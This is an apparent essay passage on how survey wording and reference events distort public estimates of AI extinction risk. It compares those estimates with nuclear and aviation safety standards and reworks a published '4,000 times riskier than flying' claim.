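One commenter proposed a slightly different version of the two missing groups. One group would see rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and the other would see common events written as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a five, 1 in 100 for the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident). This would also show whether examples of any kind lower people's answers, or only examples of rare events.

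The Forecasting Research Institute has not published an experiment on judging probabilities by something familiar, as far as its public lists of work show. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, announced that the institute was testing new ways to ask about tiny probabilities, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. It had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. A year later, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work, and the institute had posted nothing about them on its main discussion forum by November 2025.

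### Did the examples mislead people or help them?

Karger leans towards seeing 1 in 30 million, rather than 2%, as closer to the public's real opinion. Most people rarely deal with probabilities below 1%, so Karger expects examples from across the whole range to make their answers more accurate.

In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning is 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and the second by a factor of only 1.4. The lightning figure raised the estimate, which shows that reference events don't always push answers down.

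This worked because Rodriguez knew something about both dangers, including that some people are allergic to stings. Nobody knows as much about extinction caused by AI, and Karger accepts that it is a big leap from events with past frequencies to an event without any. The choice of examples may also influence the answers. Someone who reads about lightning strikes and the chance of a newborn becoming president just before a question on AI may assume that the researchers consider them comparable. The examples known from the working paper are all accidents or flukes that happen to one person at a time. A list that included past pandemics and near-misses with nuclear weapons might have led to much higher answers.

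The first survey may also be biased. Morris describes what the institute calls a "Heisenberg effect", in which people mostly ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. If this happened in the first survey, part of the 2% came from asking the question. So neither median is a reliable baseline for measuring the error in the other.

Both surveys asked people what they believed would happen, not what risk they would accept, so applying the result to tolerance is an inference. It may not hold, because a tolerability scale gives respondents the probability instead of making them invent one, and because people may hold their values more firmly than their guesses about 2100. On the other hand, facts can correct a mistaken belief about lightning or stings, but nothing comparable can correct a stated limit.

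If the inference holds and limits move as far as beliefs did, a person who would accept a risk of up to 1% in the first format would accept only 1 in 60 million in the second. This matters less if the same person also estimates the risk in the same format. Someone who believes the risk is 2% and has a 1% limit rejects AI, and still rejects it when the two numbers become 1 in 30 million and 1 in 60 million. But a regulator would probably take the limit from the public and the estimate from experts, who mostly give percentages. The experts' estimate of 3% is three times the first limit and 1.8 million times the second. A headline about how far AI exceeds the public's tolerance could therefore depend almost entirely on which survey the writer used.

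### Older experiments on the same problem

Researchers knew about each of these influences decades before anyone polled the public on AI.

A single accurate reference figure can shift people's estimates of many other risks. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans die each year from about 40 causes, such as tornadoes, diabetes and homicide. For scale, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000, both of which were true. The group given the motor vehicle figure typically gave estimates two to five times higher for the other causes.

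Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked people about the same death rates in four mathematically equivalent ways. For influenza, people who estimated deaths per 100,000 cases gave an average of 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average was 4,800, which is 6 per 100,000. The change of question lowered the estimated death rate by a factor of about 65, but people ranked the illnesses in much the same order with all four wordings. The steady ratio between AI and other causes of extinction looks like the same pattern.

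Answer options affect even people's reports of their own behaviour. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked 132 Germans how much television they watched each day. For one group, the options started at "up to half an hour" and ended at "more than two and a half hours". For the other group, the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". Only 16.2% of the first group reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% of the second. The usual explanation is that people don't count their hours, so they assume the middle of the list describes an average person and place themselves around it.

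None of these effects comes close to 600,000. Even a factor of 5 from a reference event and a factor of 65 from the format would multiply to only 325. The likely reason is that people know a fair amount about influenza and television from experience. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so the questionnaire has much more influence on people's answers about it.

According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", although the two are equal. Yet in the tournament's survey, people who answered in the "1 in X" format gave far smaller risks. The two results fit together if "1 in X" makes any given probability feel larger, because someone who wants to say "very unlikely" then has to choose a smaller probability to convey it. If so, respondents to a tolerability scale should accept fewer of the stated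 risks when the survey shows them as "1 in X" than when it shows them as percentages.

The numerator also matters, because people see "10 in 200" as riskier than "1 in 20". This complicates the advice to use the same denominator throughout a survey. Writing 1 in 100 as "10,000 in a million" makes it easier to compare with smaller risks, but may also make it look more alarming.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests giving the same statistic in several formats at once, such as a percentage followed by the number of people out of a hundred. This works well for a medical treatment. But extinction happens to everyone or to nobody, so to picture a 5% risk this way, a respondent would have to imagine a hundred copies of the Earth, five of which lose their human population. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists in cancer of the oesophagus had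 trouble with a much easier task. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and they found it very hard, if not impossible, to imagine a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics.

### Moving the markers on a tolerability scale

Suppose a survey asks whether a 1 in 10,000 risk of AI catastrophe is tolerable, and the designer wants to help respondents by adding a familiar event. Using figures from the tournament and its comment thread, the designer could truthfully write either of these sentences:

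- This is 100 times less likely than dying in a car accident at some point in your life.
- This is 30 times more likely than dying from lightning at some point in your life.

The two versions would probably produce different shares of "tolerable" answers, even though neither comparison adds any information about AI. Respondents who read the first learn that the risk is smaller than one they already run every day, while those who read the second learn that it is larger than one most people never think about.

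Even the same event can have different positions on different scales. The tournament's survey put death by lightning at 1 in 300,000 because it counted the risk over a whole lifetime. The risk scale in the air-bag experiment by Corso and colleagues used yearly risks and put it at 2 in 10 million. Lightning is therefore about 17 times higher on the first scale than on the second. If respondents set their limit at "about as likely as lightning", the designer's choice of period changes that limit by the same factor.

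Researchers could test directly for recognition-based anchoring by showing everyone the same logarithmic scale, marked with familiar events near the top for some groups and near the bottom for others. If people have limits of their own, their cut-points should be roughly the same in every group. If the cut-points follow the markers, the survey has measured the designer's placement of the markers. Cut-points that moved part of the way would be harder to interpret, because people can also learn something from a marker and sensibly change their minds.

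The choice of probabilities in a survey could affect answers in the same way as the choice of television hours. One group might label risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, while another labels 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Both groups judge 1 in 10,000, but it is the smallest risk in the first list and the largest in the second. If respondents take the middle of a list to be the ordinary case, the first group will be far more likely to call 1 in 10,000 acceptable. To avoid this, a survey could give every respondent the full range, from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, but respondents might still take the middle of that range to be the ordinary case.

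Layout could have a similar effect. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, the cancer specialists marked several probabilities on one horizontal line with labels only at 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with so few labels, and they seemed to choose their marks partly to make the spacing look pleasing. Respondents who drag the boundaries between "acceptable", "tolerable", "intolerable" and "unacceptable" along a line may well do the same. This would produce four bands of similar width, which an analyst could easily mistake for the public's actual views.

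### Choosing "as safe as flying"

Some surveys use a familiar industry in place of a number, as the Australian SARA survey did when it asked about the safety standards of commercial aviation. A respondent could choose "as safe as flying" in a few seconds without thinking about probability. Flying reminds them of what they have often heard, that planes are very safe, or safer than cars. They think AI ought to be very safe too, so the answer seems right. If the option had read "a fatal accident no more often than once in 30 million uses", the same person might not have known whether to ask for a stricter or looser standard.

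Someone who answers like this has expressed a preference for safety, which nearly everybody shares. An analyst adds the figure of 1 in 30 million afterwards by looking up how safe flying is. If flying were ten times more dangerous, most passengers wouldn't know and would presumably give the same answer. The analyst would then report a limit ten times looser, although nobody's views had changed.

Researchers could test for this by replacing flying with an industry that has a worse reputation. They might tell half the respondents that an AI system would be as safe as flying and the other half that it would be as safe as nuclear power, and give both groups the same probability of death. If people care about the size of the risk, the two groups should accept the system about equally often, so much higher acceptance in the flying group would mean the name is affecting the answer. A third version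 with an obscure activity that has the same death rate would also be useful, since the activity would have no reputation to affect the answer.

A good reply to these objections is that people often say what they want by pointing to an example. A customer who asks a paint shop to match their front door can't state the colour's wavelength, but they have a definite preference and the shop can match it. Similarly, a person who says "as safe as flying" may mean it quite precisely and leave the measurement to experts. On this view, asking for a bare number is worse than asking for a comparison, because it makes people express a preference in units they never use. Hsee's work on evaluability supports this reply, since a number that means nothing on its own becomes easier to judge beside something familiar. A comparison can also convey more than a number does, because some of SARA's respondents may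 have wanted airline-style inspections and crash investigations rather than a particular death rate.

An AI system could be "as safe as flying" in many ways. Its risk could be the same per use, per year or per person, or it could undergo the same inspections as aircraft but have a very different death rate. A plane crash also kills at most a few hundred people, so flying offers no example of harm on the scale of an AI catastrophe. People who answer "as safe as flying" are probably sincere, but their answer doesn't show which comparison they mean, so we can't derive an acceptable probability from it.

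Follow-up questions would recover some of this. After people choose flying as the comparison, researchers can tell them the risk per flight and ask whether that is what they meant, and whether they would still choose flying if the risk turned out to be ten times higher. They can also ask whether people would accept a system with airline-style inspections but a higher risk. The answers would help show whether people had the number or the inspections in mind, since those thinking of the inspections wouldn't much mind a higher risk.

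### Do experts do the same?

If familiar numbers also influence experts, their estimates, which a regulator would compare with the public's limit, are uncertain for the same reason. Nobody has repeated the follow-up survey with the tournament's experts or superforecasters. Karger said in 2024 that the institute might do so.

The institute's employee expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts had already formed views about these risks and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that the new format lowered the experts' estimates by four orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' by three, instead of nearly six. The experts' 3% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000. Both would be close to the lifetime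 risk from lightning, and the well-known disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear. No published result rules out reductions of this size.

The wording of questions about AI affects experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers either for the year by which an event would have a given chance of having happened, such as 50%, or for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. A perfectly consistent person would describe the same beliefs either way, but the framing changed the answers to every prediction question in the survey, so the study averaged the two versions.

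Averaging is reasonable when two framings give answers of similar size, but it fails for gaps as large as the one in the public survey. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, because the smaller number contributes practically nothing. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 39,000. An analyst averaging the two formats would have to choose between these results, which differ by a factor of nearly 400.

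Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee skill at estimating its probabilities either. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) reports that people tend to overestimate the chances of rare events, and that experts are sometimes poorly calibrated even in their own field. Doctors and engineers can at least learn from past cases, but unprecedented events have none. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge limits to what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events.

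The tournament's participants were better forecasters than the public. By 2025, 38 of its questions had known answers, and on these the public sample did about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But accuracy on those questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use it to tell whose estimate of extinction risk is closer to the truth. The specialists' small percentages could also be too low. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

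Experts who already have an opinion may be less swayed by a list of reference events, but some of those opinions could have come from familiar numbers. Before the tournament, the philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of his personal risk estimates in *The Precipice*, including 10% for AI over the next century. Karger recalls experts in the tournament who based their forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who objected that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. An expert who has repeated "10%" for years would probably give the same answer in any format, so the estimate would look stable even though the expert had borrowed it from someone else.

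## What risks do nuclear and aviation standards allow?

When a survey respondent says AI should be "as safe as flying", someone else has to find the number for that level of risk. Regulators have published several numbers for aviation and nuclear power, and they limit quite different things, from the risk of death for a person living near a nuclear plant to the failure of a single aircraft system.

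Most of the British nuclear figures are in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which succeeded HSE as nuclear safety regulator and last revised the document in 2020. The American nuclear figures go back to a 1986 policy statement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, explains how the commission arrived at them. The airliner figure is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

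| Regulator | What the figure limits | Figure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE and ONR | One member of the public's risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Guideline |
| ONR | All accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more | Upper level 1 in 100,000 a year, lower level 1 in 10 million | Guideline |
| HSE | Accidents at a major industrial site that kill 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | Guideline |
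| NRC | An average neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year | Goal |
| NRC | Risk of fatal cancer from a plant for people living nearby | 0.1% of the risk from other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 a year | Goal |
| NRC | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Working figure |
| NRC | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor per year | Proposed guideline |
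| FAA | Each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Guidance on a binding rule |

The yearly equivalents of the two 0.1% goals are based on American death rates from around the time of the policy, which were roughly 1 in 2,000 a year for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the probability, usually per year, that a hazard kills one particular person. Societal risk relates the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once to the number killed. Suppose two chemical plants each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that kills everyone within a kilometre. Ten people live that close to the first plant and 10,000 to the second. Each of these people faces the same individual risk, but the second plant poses a greater societal risk because an explosion there would kill 1,000 times as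 many people.

Analysts plot societal risk as a frequency-number (F-N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are logarithmic. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 50.

Take an invented plant with three possible accidents: a fire that kills 10 people (1 in 1,000 a year), an explosion that kills 60 (1 in 10,000) and a toxic release that kills 200 (1 in 20,000). To find the point on the curve at 50 deaths, an analyst adds the frequencies of the explosion and the release:

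1/10,000 + 1/20,000 = 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700 a year

HSE regards accidents that kill 50 or more people as intolerable if they are more frequent than 1 in 5,000 a year, so this plant narrowly passes. Only the toxic release would kill 100 or more, and its frequency is 1 in 20,000 a year. At a nuclear site, that would be five times ONR's upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year.

A regulator can also draw a limit line across the whole chart, and its slope determines how much weight large accidents get relative to small ones. If the permitted frequency halves whenever the number of deaths doubles, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Many people would consider the single disaster worse. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed giving large accidents modestly more weight by raising the number of early deaths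 to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 early deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000.

ONR sets a level for accidents that cause "100 or more" deaths but no separate level for larger accidents, so one that kills 100 people and one that kills 100,000 each count once towards the same total.

### Nuclear power in the UK

HSE set both boundaries for an individual member of the public. Its upper boundary for workers is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year.

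ONR applies the public boundaries to the combined risk from accidents at all the facilities on a site, and it has stricter levels for single facilities. If a facility only just met those stricter levels, the person most at risk outside the site would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it. In discussing thresholds for AI, Koessler and colleagues give the public boundaries "per plant-year", which could wrongly suggest that each reactor is allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000.

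The level for accidents that kill 100 or more people covers both immediate and eventual deaths. ONR expects most of these deaths to be from cancer, among very large populations exposed to very low doses of radiation. Operators add up the deaths over 100 years but count only people in the UK. The level also stands in for harms that ONR doesn't measure directly, such as environmental damage and cleanup costs.

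None of these probabilities has legal status. The law requires operators to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the probabilities to decide where to push hardest for reductions. An old site above the upper level can sometimes keep operating if nothing practicable would reduce the risk in the short term, but ONR expects a plan to reduce it and considers closing the site. ONR also warns inspectors against arguing over small refinements to a calculation, since moving an estimate across a threshold "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

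By law, a nuclear site in normal operation may not expose anyone outside it to more than 1 millisievert of radiation a year, which ONR equates to a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000 a year. Inspectors can check doses with instruments, but they have to judge the probability of an accident from the operator's analysis.

HSE's criterion for 50 deaths is weaker still. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites such as chemical works and fuel depots, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk. In the short term, HSE asks operators to make low-cost or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily.

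ONR's draft revision of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), published for consultation, keeps all the figures given here. ONR renames the lower level from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target or objective. This matters to anyone borrowing the number for AI, because 1 in a million is the point at which a regulator with limited staff stops looking for improvements, and it was never meant as a complete statement of what the public finds acceptable.

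### Nuclear power in the US

The NRC's 1986 policy begins with two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to individuals' life and health. The second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

The NRC then set two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special reason for concern. It added that a higher risk would not necessarily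 be significant.

Because these objectives are percentages of other risks, the nuclear risk they permit rises and falls with those risks. If a country halved its deaths from road crashes, falls and other accidents, the first objective would permit half as much nuclear risk, even if nobody had reconsidered how much is acceptable.

Both objectives concern risk to individuals, although one of the qualitative goals is about society. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective doesn't depend on how many people a plant might harm. A plant with 500 neighbours and one with 500,000 could meet it equally well.

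The NRC also uses figures for events inside the plant, which are easier to estimate than deaths outside it. These figures support the health objectives, but they did not come solely from the 0.1% ratio. In 1980, before the commission proposed the ratio, the advisory committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for a large-scale fuel melt. The NRC included a similar core-melt figure in its 1983 trial policy but dropped it from the final version. In 1987 the committee recommended it again as a test of how well plants prevent accidents, and the commission supported the idea.

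If 100 reactors each only just met a standard of one core melt per 10,000 years, a core would melt in one of them about once a century.

The 1986 policy proposed a limit of 1 in a million per reactor per year for a large release of radioactive material, subject to further study by the staff. The committee wanted no more than a 1 in 10 chance that a core melt would lead to a large release. A plant that just met this figure and the committee's core melt figure of 1 in 10,000 per year would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large release each year, ten times the proposed limit.

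The policy says that the goals don't replace the NRC's regulations and can't be the sole basis for licensing a plant. When commissioners later considered changes to the policy, they told NRC staff to state in it that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. A plant therefore doesn't break the law just by missing a goal.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

US regulations require aircraft makers to show that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one. A catastrophic failure condition is a state of the aircraft's systems that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. In its circular, the FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion or less per flight-hour.

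British authorities worked out this number while certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde and writing the general rules that followed. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They wanted a new aircraft to do no worse. Adding up the probabilities of every possible hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

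1. Severe accidents from all causes: 1 in 1,000,000 per flight-hour
2. Share caused by aircraft systems: 10%, or 1 in 10,000,000
3. Share for each of 100 failure conditions: 1 in 1,000,000,000

The last step depends on a convenient round number of failure conditions. If the authorities had assumed 1,000, the resulting figure would have been one in ten billion, for the same total risk.

The total risk across a fleet also looks less reassuring than the limit for a single failure condition. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, each at the limit, the fleet would average nine catastrophic failures over the same period.

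The FAA sets limits for milder failures too. A "hazardous" failure, which might seriously injure or kill a small number of people, should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight-hours. For a "major" failure, which might cause distress and perhaps injuries, the limit is once in 100,000 flight-hours. Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100.

The law requires that failures be "extremely improbable", but the circular has no legal force, and manufacturers may demonstrate compliance another way. The FAA can also count a calculated probability of 3 in a billion as "on the order of" 1 in a billion. But a low calculated probability isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

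The FAA states that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". The figures leave out many causes of fatal accidents. The FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of mistakes by pilots or mechanics, and separate rules cover the strength of the airframe and some violent engine failures.

A passenger cares about the chance of dying on a flight from any cause. Noetel, writing about the Australian survey, put this at 1 in 30 million. For a two-hour flight, that is 1 in 60 million per hour, about 17 times the limit of 1 in a billion for a single failure condition. Citing that limit as the risk of flying makes flying look much safer than it is.

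The comparison reverses if all 100 failure conditions are included. On a two-hour flight, an aircraft with every condition at its limit would have a 1 in 5 million chance of a catastrophic system failure. That is six times Noetel's figure for deaths from all causes. Some passengers may survive such failures, and real airliners probably do better than the guideline requires.

Published accident rates are also confusing because they use several units. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that statisticians count accidents per million flights, departures or flight-hours. It prefers flight-hours because, in its view, time spent at risk relates best to people's lives. Risk per flight is arguably more useful to a passenger deciding whether to take a trip.

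### How regulators chose the numbers

Aviation standards started from past performance, and the FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed using them and its other safety rules have remained acceptably safe in service. British nuclear regulators also looked at experience, and ONR's 2026 draft says the HSE framework rests on "actual industrial information". A limit chosen this way reflects what an industry had already achieved, which isn't necessarily what people would have chosen.

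HSE also compared industrial risks with familiar ones. Its boundaries for individual risk match several examples in its table of everyday risks:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's example | Boundary at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Work in high-risk groups in industries such as mining | Unacceptable for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | Unacceptable for the public |
| 1 in a million | Gas fire or explosion at home | Broadly acceptable |

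This method infers what risks people will tolerate from their behaviour. But HSE itself observed that people demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it than when they choose it. People at least partly choose to drive, but they may have no choice about living downwind of an existing reactor. So 1 in 10,000 looks generous to the industry, though HSE meant it as a ceiling and not a target.

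The American advisory committee compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, and estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It therefore proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from nuclear accidents for the same amount of electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. The final policy kept the comparison with other sources of electricity but not the numbers.

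The limits also depended on whether engineers could meet them and prove that they had. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that core melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and several failures at once. It therefore wanted separate limits on the melt and on the release that might follow. ONR relaxed one of its targets for workers after finding it almost ten times as demanding as its other guidance. It declined to tighten another because it considered the stricter target beyond what was reasonably practicable.

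These methods left a lot of room for disagreement. Chauncey Starr, by then at the US electricity industry's research institute, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year for an individual's risk, based on the risks of routine living. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed 1 in 100,000. The reactor company General Atomic offered two policies on societal risk. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, one would have allowed accidents causing 100 cancer deaths and the other only 0.1. The people behind all these proposals knew the technology well, so expertise alone didn't determine the answer.

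### How much did the public shape the figures?

In Britain, public pressure affected whether regulators published limits more than it affected the limits themselves. After the Sizewell B inquiry, Layfield wanted HSE to publish its document on tolerable risk "as a first step", so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on it. In November 1988, HSE published all the comments it had received.

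A second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, then examined HSE's document in public. The barrister Michael Barnes, who led it, broadly accepted HSE's account. In his 1990 report, he concluded that an accident causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. HSE adopted this figure in its 1992 revision, and it became the basis for ONR's upper level for 100 or more deaths. This is the clearest case of a public process shaping one of the figures, though the inquiry reached it by studying the evidence at length, not by surveying public opinion.

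HSE consulted again before extending its framework to other industries in 2001. Most comments were favourable, and HSE reported that nobody had identified an area where its proposed criteria would cause difficulties. A consultation like this can reveal serious objections, but people who didn't object to 1 in 10,000 might not have objected to 1 in 30,000 either.

In 1954, the US Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear hazards but left the regulator to define it. In 1976, while answering questions from Congress, the advisory committee suggested a numerical criterion. Under it, a serious reactor accident, with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash, should happen no more than once in a million years per reactor.

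After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission called for a clearer safety philosophy. In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held two workshops for people from industry, universities, public interest groups and elsewhere. It asked them what degree of safety was "mandatory or desirable", and they discussed ethics and politics as well as engineering. The workshops allowed much fuller discussion than a survey question does, but the participants weren't a representative sample of Americans.

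In 1982 the NRC published a draft policy for comment. It described its views on acceptable risk as preliminary and hoped that a clearer policy would improve public understanding and confidence. It revised the draft in 1983 after comments from the advisory committee, industry and the public, tried it out for two years, and issued the final version in 1986. By then it had dropped the core-melt figure and a rule for weighing safety against cost, and had reduced the area for the cancer objective from 50 miles around a plant to 10. The 0.1% ratio, which matters most to the question of how much risk is acceptable, stayed the same throughout.

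This history only partly supports the claim by Khlaaf and Myers West that American safety limits came out of broad democratic deliberation. The NRC consulted widely and published its reasoning, and presidents appoint its commissioners with the Senate's consent. But elected representatives didn't choose the numbers, and the advisory committee's proposals influenced the numbers more than any identifiable public comment did. The claim is weaker still for aviation. In the FAA's account, officials derived the one-in-a-billion figure from an accident rate, a rough percentage and an assumed number of failure conditions, and passengers had no part in choosing it.

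## Can survey answers be compared with nuclear and aviation standards?

Noetel makes the boldest comparison between a survey answer and an industry's safety record, claiming that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard that 94% of Australians expect. AI experts' forecasts raise the multiple to 30,000. Noetel asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day.

### Where "4,000 times" comes from

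Noetel's article doesn't show the working, but its figures fit a simple calculation. It gives forecasts of catastrophe between 2% and 12% by 2100. These look like the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths or more, a tenth of humanity. For extinction caused by AI, the same two groups gave 0.38% and 3%. Suppose extinction kills all 8 billion people and any lesser catastrophe kills exactly 800 million:

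| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million | 3% × 8 billion = 240 million |
| Lesser catastrophe | 1.62% × 800 million = 13 million | 9% × 800 million = 72 million |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 43.4 million | 312 million |
| Per year, over 74 years | 586,000 | 4.2 million |
| Divided by 150 aviation deaths a year | 3,900 | 28,100 |

Both results round to the published multiples, so this is probably how they were calculated, though other assumptions could produce the same numbers. The Dreamliner comparison is also consistent with this method, since 586,000 deaths a year is about 1,600 a day, or five full planes.

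The superforecasters, however, predicted a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens by 2100 and a 2% chance that at least 800 million people die, rather than a steady toll. About 70% of the expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction, which Noetel's article doesn't mention.

The aviation benchmark is harder to defend. Noetel gives aviation's record as a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and also as about 150 deaths a year. These figures are consistent, because airlines carry roughly 4.5 billion passengers a year (150 × 30 million). But the annual death toll depends on how much people fly as well as how safe each flight is. If everyone flew twice as often on equally safe planes, aviation would kill 300 people a year, and AI would be only 2,000 times riskier instead of 4,000.

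Dividing by 150 therefore compares the risk from AI with an average person's risk from flying, based on a little over one flight every two years. Someone who flies every week has a yearly risk of about 1.7 in a million from flying. The superforecasters' numbers imply that the same person's yearly risk from AI is about 73 in a million, which is 42 times higher. The same forecast and airline safety record can thus produce a multiple of 42 or 3,900, depending on how often the person flies.

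### Converting everything to 2026–2100

Risks can be compared fairly only over the same period. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, a yearly risk of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)⁷⁴, or about 74 × p for small risks. The UK's upper limit on risk to a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, becomes 0.74%.

Converting aviation figures to a total risk also requires an assumption about exposure. At a risk of 1 in 30 million per flight, someone who flew once a day until 2100 would take about 27,000 flights and face a total risk of 0.09%. The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to a single failure condition. A system that ran continuously until 2100 would run for about 649,000 hours, so the risk from that condition would be 0.065% at the limit.

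The last column of the table compares each result with a 2% risk of extinction by 2100.

| Standard | Chance by 2100 | A 2% risk is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| UK upper limit for one person, 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.74% | 2.7 |
| One flight a day at 1 in 30 million | 0.09% | 22 |
| ONR upper level for accidents killing 100 or more, 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.074% | 27 |
| FAA limit for one failure condition, run without pause | 0.065% | 31 |
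| UK "broadly acceptable" boundary, 1 in a million a year | 0.0074% | 270 |
| An average person's flying, about 42 flights | 0.00014% | 14,000 |

The same 2% AI forecast is anywhere from about three to many thousands of times the benchmark, depending on which benchmark is used. Much of the spread comes from comparing different kinds of number. The UK upper limit sets a maximum, while the flying figures describe what a very safe industry has achieved. Any new technology will look worse against the best performance of an old one than against a legal or regulatory limit, and a writer can choose either comparison.

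A 2% risk by 2100 can also be converted into a yearly risk. Spread evenly, it is 1 − 0.98^(1/74), or about 2.7 in 10,000 a year. Forecasters don't expect the risk to be spread evenly, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These estimates imply a yearly risk of roughly 22 in 10,000 until 2030, 21 in 10,000 from then until 2050, and 11 in 10,000 after that. An average to 2100 hides the higher risk in the earlier years, which would matter to a regulator with a yearly limit.

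Even careful papers can be misleading about units. *Affirmative safety* (2024) says in its main text that American nuclear plants keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1%, and explains in a footnote that this means 0.1% of certain other risks people face. A reader who missed the footnote and took 0.1% as a yearly probability would think the goal for prompt deaths was 2,000 times looser than it is. Ziosi and colleagues repeat the misleading unit "per plant-year" that Koessler and colleagues used for the UK limits.

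### When everyone is at risk

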